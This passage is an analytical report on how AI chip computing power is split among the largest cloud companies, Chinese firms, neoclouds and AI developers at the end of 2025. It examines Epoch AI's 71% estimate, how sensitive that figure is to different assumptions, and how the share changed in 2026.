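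The five companies own around 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips, but 71% of the world total for all AI chips. Most of the difference comes from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

### Who owns the rest

CoreWeave is probably the largest single owner outside the five, and it isn't far behind Oracle. Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave is unusually precise because the company publishes so much about its data centers. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which grew from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converts that growth into chips, allowing for newer models' higher power use, and adds chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed. The result is about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. At typical rental prices, the installed chips would have earned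 about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI estimates xAI's holding from the capacity of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. These had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the count mostly leaves out chips until a data center starts running them. Epoch AI counts Tesla separately from xAI, under "Other". Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

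Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta each owned alone. The Chinese share has fallen over time. Chinese companies got about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia through official channels, and Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power.

The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the median estimate would raise the Chinese share to roughly 9%. The five companies' 71% would change little, because Nvidia's sales already include these chips. Epoch AI assumes that most went through server makers and small Asian cloud companies, so counting them as Chinese mainly moves them out of "Other".

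There is no full breakdown of the remaining 17%. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of the Nvidia chips in that share. Nvidia says the customers for its "sovereign AI" projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

### Why Epoch AI's announcements differ

Epoch AI's estimate of the five companies' share varies by source. Network World reported it as "more than 60%" on April 10, 2026. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Its launch announcement, dated April 6, now reads "over 70%".

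A correction probably explains the difference. Until April 15, Epoch AI's ownership data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", according to its *Changelog* (2026). This made the world total about 1 million H100-equivalents too high. The five companies in the table hold about 14.25 million, which is 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected 20 million. The 68% figure fits both "more than 60%" and "about two-thirds". Epoch AI appears to have updated the launch announcement after the correction, so articles from the first half of April 2026 may give a lower share than the page they cite.

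## How far could the estimates be off, and did the share hold in 2026?

By Epoch AI's estimate of 71%, the five companies had about 14.25 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Each row below changes only one part of that calculation.

| Change | Five companies' share |
|---|---|
| No change | 71% |
| Leave out Meta | 60% |
| Leave out Oracle | 66% |
| Add xAI | 74% |
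| Use Nvidia's original Hyperscale percentages | 67% |
| Assume Nvidia sold 20% more computing power | 70% |
| Assume Nvidia sold 20% less | 73% |
| Count TPUs at half their rated speed | 68% |
| Add 500,000 H100-equivalents of Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips | 72% |
| Count only running chips, if every idle chip belonged to the five | 64% |
| Treat the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use as their own | 57% |

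Changing the list of companies can change the share more than a fairly large measurement error would. A count of the big cloud companies should probably leave out Meta, which makes their share 60%. Adding xAI makes more sense for 2026 than for 2025, because its parent company SpaceX has since started renting out chips.

### Purchases from Nvidia

Epoch AI assumes that the five companies provided about 53% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024 and over 55% in 2025. Nvidia's original Hyperscale series gives 46.7% and 54.5% for the fiscal years that nearly match. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was new that year, and the later percentage should get twice the weight:

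(1/3 × 46.7%) + (2/3 × 54.5%) = 51.9%

The hyperscalers' lower prices raise this to about 54% of the chips, compared with the roughly 60% that Epoch AI estimates.

How much those six points change the world share depends on Nvidia's part of the total. Epoch AI can't identify the owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. Its "everyone else" category holds about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, mostly Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's total must be around 13 million. Six percent of that is about 0.8 million, and subtracting it from the five companies' holdings leaves them with 67% of the world total.

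That is probably too low, because the original series seems to leave out at least one large cloud provider.

An error in the number of chips Nvidia sold would matter less, because most of the extra or missing chips would belong to the five companies. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% intervals for individual estimates mostly span a factor of about two. The Nvidia total is more certain, because the company disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, and Epoch AI checks its model against those numbers.

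### The choice of unit

Epoch AI measures chips by their 8-bit speed because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. Using 16-bit speed instead would usually change the comparison between chips little, since a chip's speed tends to halve when the numbers double in length.

The conversion to H100-equivalents relies on a rating that measures only arithmetic speed. A chip running a large model often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips, so the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

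In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times in a year, while rated computing power grew 2.6 times. If both figures describe the total stock, the chips added during the year were much better at this work than their ratings suggest:

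(4.6 − 1) ÷ (2.6 − 1) = 2.25

One H100-equivalent of new chips did as much work as 2.25 H100-equivalents of older ones. Measuring ownership by work done therefore gives a larger share to whoever bought most recently. This would probably raise the five companies' share for the end of 2025, because their share had been growing.

The index could also change how Google's TPUs compare with Nvidia's GPUs, which matters because TPUs are the largest part of the five companies' advantage in chips not made by Nvidia. But if a TPU did half the work its rating implies, the five companies' share would still be 68%.

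### Chips that the count leaves out

Counting Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips would barely change the share. Epoch AI says Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own, and Omdia's estimate for Microsoft was 200,000 in 2024. Many of these chips are probably slower than an H100, so 500,000 H100-equivalents is a generous allowance, and it would add only one percentage point to the share.

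The omission will matter more from 2027. Microsoft plans to make its Maia chips the main hardware for running AI in its products and to use enough of them to draw several gigawatts, according to *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meta has ordered 1 gigawatt of custom chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2027, according to *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (MarketBeat, 2026).

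Smuggled chips would noticeably lower the 71% estimate only if Nvidia had mistakenly attributed many of them to hyperscalers, and Epoch AI assumes it didn't. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but the effect should be small because so much of the stock dates from 2024 and 2025.

### Are the chips running?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of the AI industry, thinks many of the chips Nvidia has sold aren't in use. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by hyperscalers and neoclouds that take years to install the chips.

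His main evidence is about Microsoft. In August 2026, Zitron and The Guardian reported that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian report on the investigation, says, citing internal documents, that these chips were in operation, and adds that experts had projected twice as many. Zitron later added that the chips amounted to 1.993 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg reported in September that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of chips "sitting in inventory" because there was nowhere to plug them in.

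This fleet is hard to convert into H100-equivalents. Dividing 1.993 gigawatts by 2.2 million chips gives about 906 watts per chip, but an H100 and its share of the server need about 1,472 watts, by Epoch AI's estimate, and newer chips need over 2,000. The fleet may include many older, weaker chips. Epoch AI's figures for the Abilene data center imply 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, Microsoft would have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or fewer if its chips are older.

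The 1.993 gigawatts may instead cover only the chips and not the servers around them. A fleet of two-thirds Hoppers and one-third Blackwells would then average about 900 watts per chip, which fits well, and would equal about 3.3 million H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft had bought just under 3.5 million by the end of 2025. On the higher reading, Microsoft was running about that many in August 2026, which implies a delay of seven or eight months between purchase and use. On the lower reading, the delay is more than a year. Both delays are much longer than the one quarter in Epoch AI's main scenario. Zitron couldn't establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI, and if it didn't, the delay is shorter.

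Other evidence suggests faster installation. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and by late that year it was deploying chips within weeks of getting access to a building. Zitron estimated in March 2026 that only 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity came online worldwide in 2025, according to daily.dev's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*. That seems too low, because OpenAI alone reported an increase of 1.3 gigawatts that year, which would leave only 1.7 gigawatts for Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and everyone else.

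Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also considers a two-quarter delay, which would mean that only about 12 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The Microsoft figures make this more plausible, at least for hyperscalers, than a one-quarter delay, which would mean 16 million were running. Epoch AI also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. This is evidence against weak demand for the chips, but it is consistent with a shortage of powered buildings.

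Slow installation doesn't change the 71%, because a chip in a warehouse still belongs to the company that bought it, but it could change the share of running chips. If every owner had the same fraction of its chips idle, the five would still have 71% of those running. If the five owned all 4 million idle units in the one-quarter scenario, they would have 10.25 million of the 16 million running units, or 64%. If there were 8 million idle units and the five owned them all, their share would be 52%. Both cases are extreme, since neoclouds also wait for buildings and power.

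### Counting clusters and sites

Public counts of installed chips, which could avoid the problems with sales data, are still too incomplete to use.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues (2025), found that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in its dataset, up from 40% in 2019. Governments and academic institutions owned most of the rest. The United States had about 75% of the dataset's computing power and China 15%. But according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The 80% share also includes far more companies than the five largest cloud companies.

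Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs in publicly known clusters as of July 2026. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers by the previous October, so the list covers less than 12% of those shipped. It covers some owners much better than others. xAI's Colossus 1 accounts for 200,000 of the listed GPUs and Meta's AI clusters for 49,152, though Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers in 2024 alone. An estimate based on this list would therefore badly understate the hyperscalers' share.

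The same index lists about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell GPUs as deployed, under 5% of all those it lists as deployed, being installed or announced. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene alone had about 100,000 Blackwells installed by September 2025, so the index's low count is weak support for Zitron.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's survey of data centers, which uses satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). That leaves out more than half of the total, and satellite images don't show who owns the chips inside a building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* labels Meta the "speculative" owner of the chips at one site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after revising its assessment of which chips were there.

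Customs records provide a more useful check. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). The Chinese figure is close to the roughly 9% that Chinese companies would own if smuggled chips were included. The American figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% share only by coincidence, since it includes chips owned by CoreWeave and xAI and leaves out those in hyperscalers' data centers abroad.

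### Owning chips and using them

At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's. By November 2026 the site had reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Oracle's holdings may therefore be growing quickly, with much of the growth going to a single customer, OpenAI.

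In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
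| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of those chips. If the five companies owned all 2.9 million, counting them as the two developers' chips instead would lower the five companies' share to 57%. The actual drop would be smaller, because CoreWeave owns some of the chips.

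Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. The neocloud Nscale has committed 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs to Microsoft, according to Air Street Press. Each counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Microsoft would control about 500,000 H100-equivalents that it doesn't own.

Control of chips can also change without a change in ownership. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, while SpaceX remained the owner.

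### Did the share fall in 2026?

The 71% estimate stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 weren't final when it made the calculation. Sales are the only basis for judging whether the share has risen or fallen since then.

After any period of buying, a company's share of the stock is a weighted average of its old share and its share of the new chips:

new share = (old stock × old share + new chips × share of new chips) ÷ (old stock + new chips)

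The five companies' share of the stock would fall from 71% only if their share of purchases dropped below 71%. If their share of purchases fell from 80% to 75%, their share of the stock would keep rising. For example, if the world's stock doubled from 20 million to 40 million, the five would own 73% of it if they bought 75% of the new chips, and 66% if they bought 60%.

The world's stock of AI chips roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026. The world had bought about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, and growth of 2.6 times in a year would bring that to about 42 million by September 2026. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grow about 2.5 times a year, which gives a similar total.

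Nvidia's newer sales pull the five companies' share down. Excluding SpaceX's estimated purchases, Hyperscale made up only about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the April and July 2026 quarters, because ACIE revenue was growing faster. Allowing for discounts, the five companies probably got about 52% of Nvidia's new chips, compared with 60% of those it sold earlier.

TPUs have the opposite effect on the share. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. The third-quarter shipments equaled half the TPU computing power Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

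But Google no longer owns all TPUs. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom, starting with a $10 billion order that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, attributed to Anthropic in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE (2025)). Broadcom's target for 2026 was 1 gigawatt, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, those chips equal about 1.4 million H100s.

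These chips have begun to arrive. Epoch AI's data-center survey shows Anthropic's Lake Mariner site growing from 25,100 to 125,600 TPUs at the end of October 2026. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping finance the purchases, with a first $35 billion completed in June, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The legal owner may therefore be a financing vehicle, but it won't be Google.

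A rough estimate for the third quarter of 2026 starts with Epoch AI's growth rate, which implies about 8 million H100-equivalents of new chips. If Google kept all of its TPUs, equal to 2 million H100s, and the five companies got 52% of the other chips, they took 64% of the total. If a fifth of the TPUs went to Anthropic, they took 59%. Amazon's Trainium chips would raise either figure by a few points, because Amazon keeps all of them. If the five companies took 60% to 67% of new chips over the nine months to September 2026, their share of the stock would have fallen to between 66% and 69%.

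The share probably fell, but only by a few points. The largest unknown is how much Trainium capacity Amazon added. Even if Google had kept every TPU, Amazon would have needed to add about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of Trainium in that quarter to hold the share at 71%. By comparison, the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs Trainium chips for Anthropic, had reached 818,000 in total by October.
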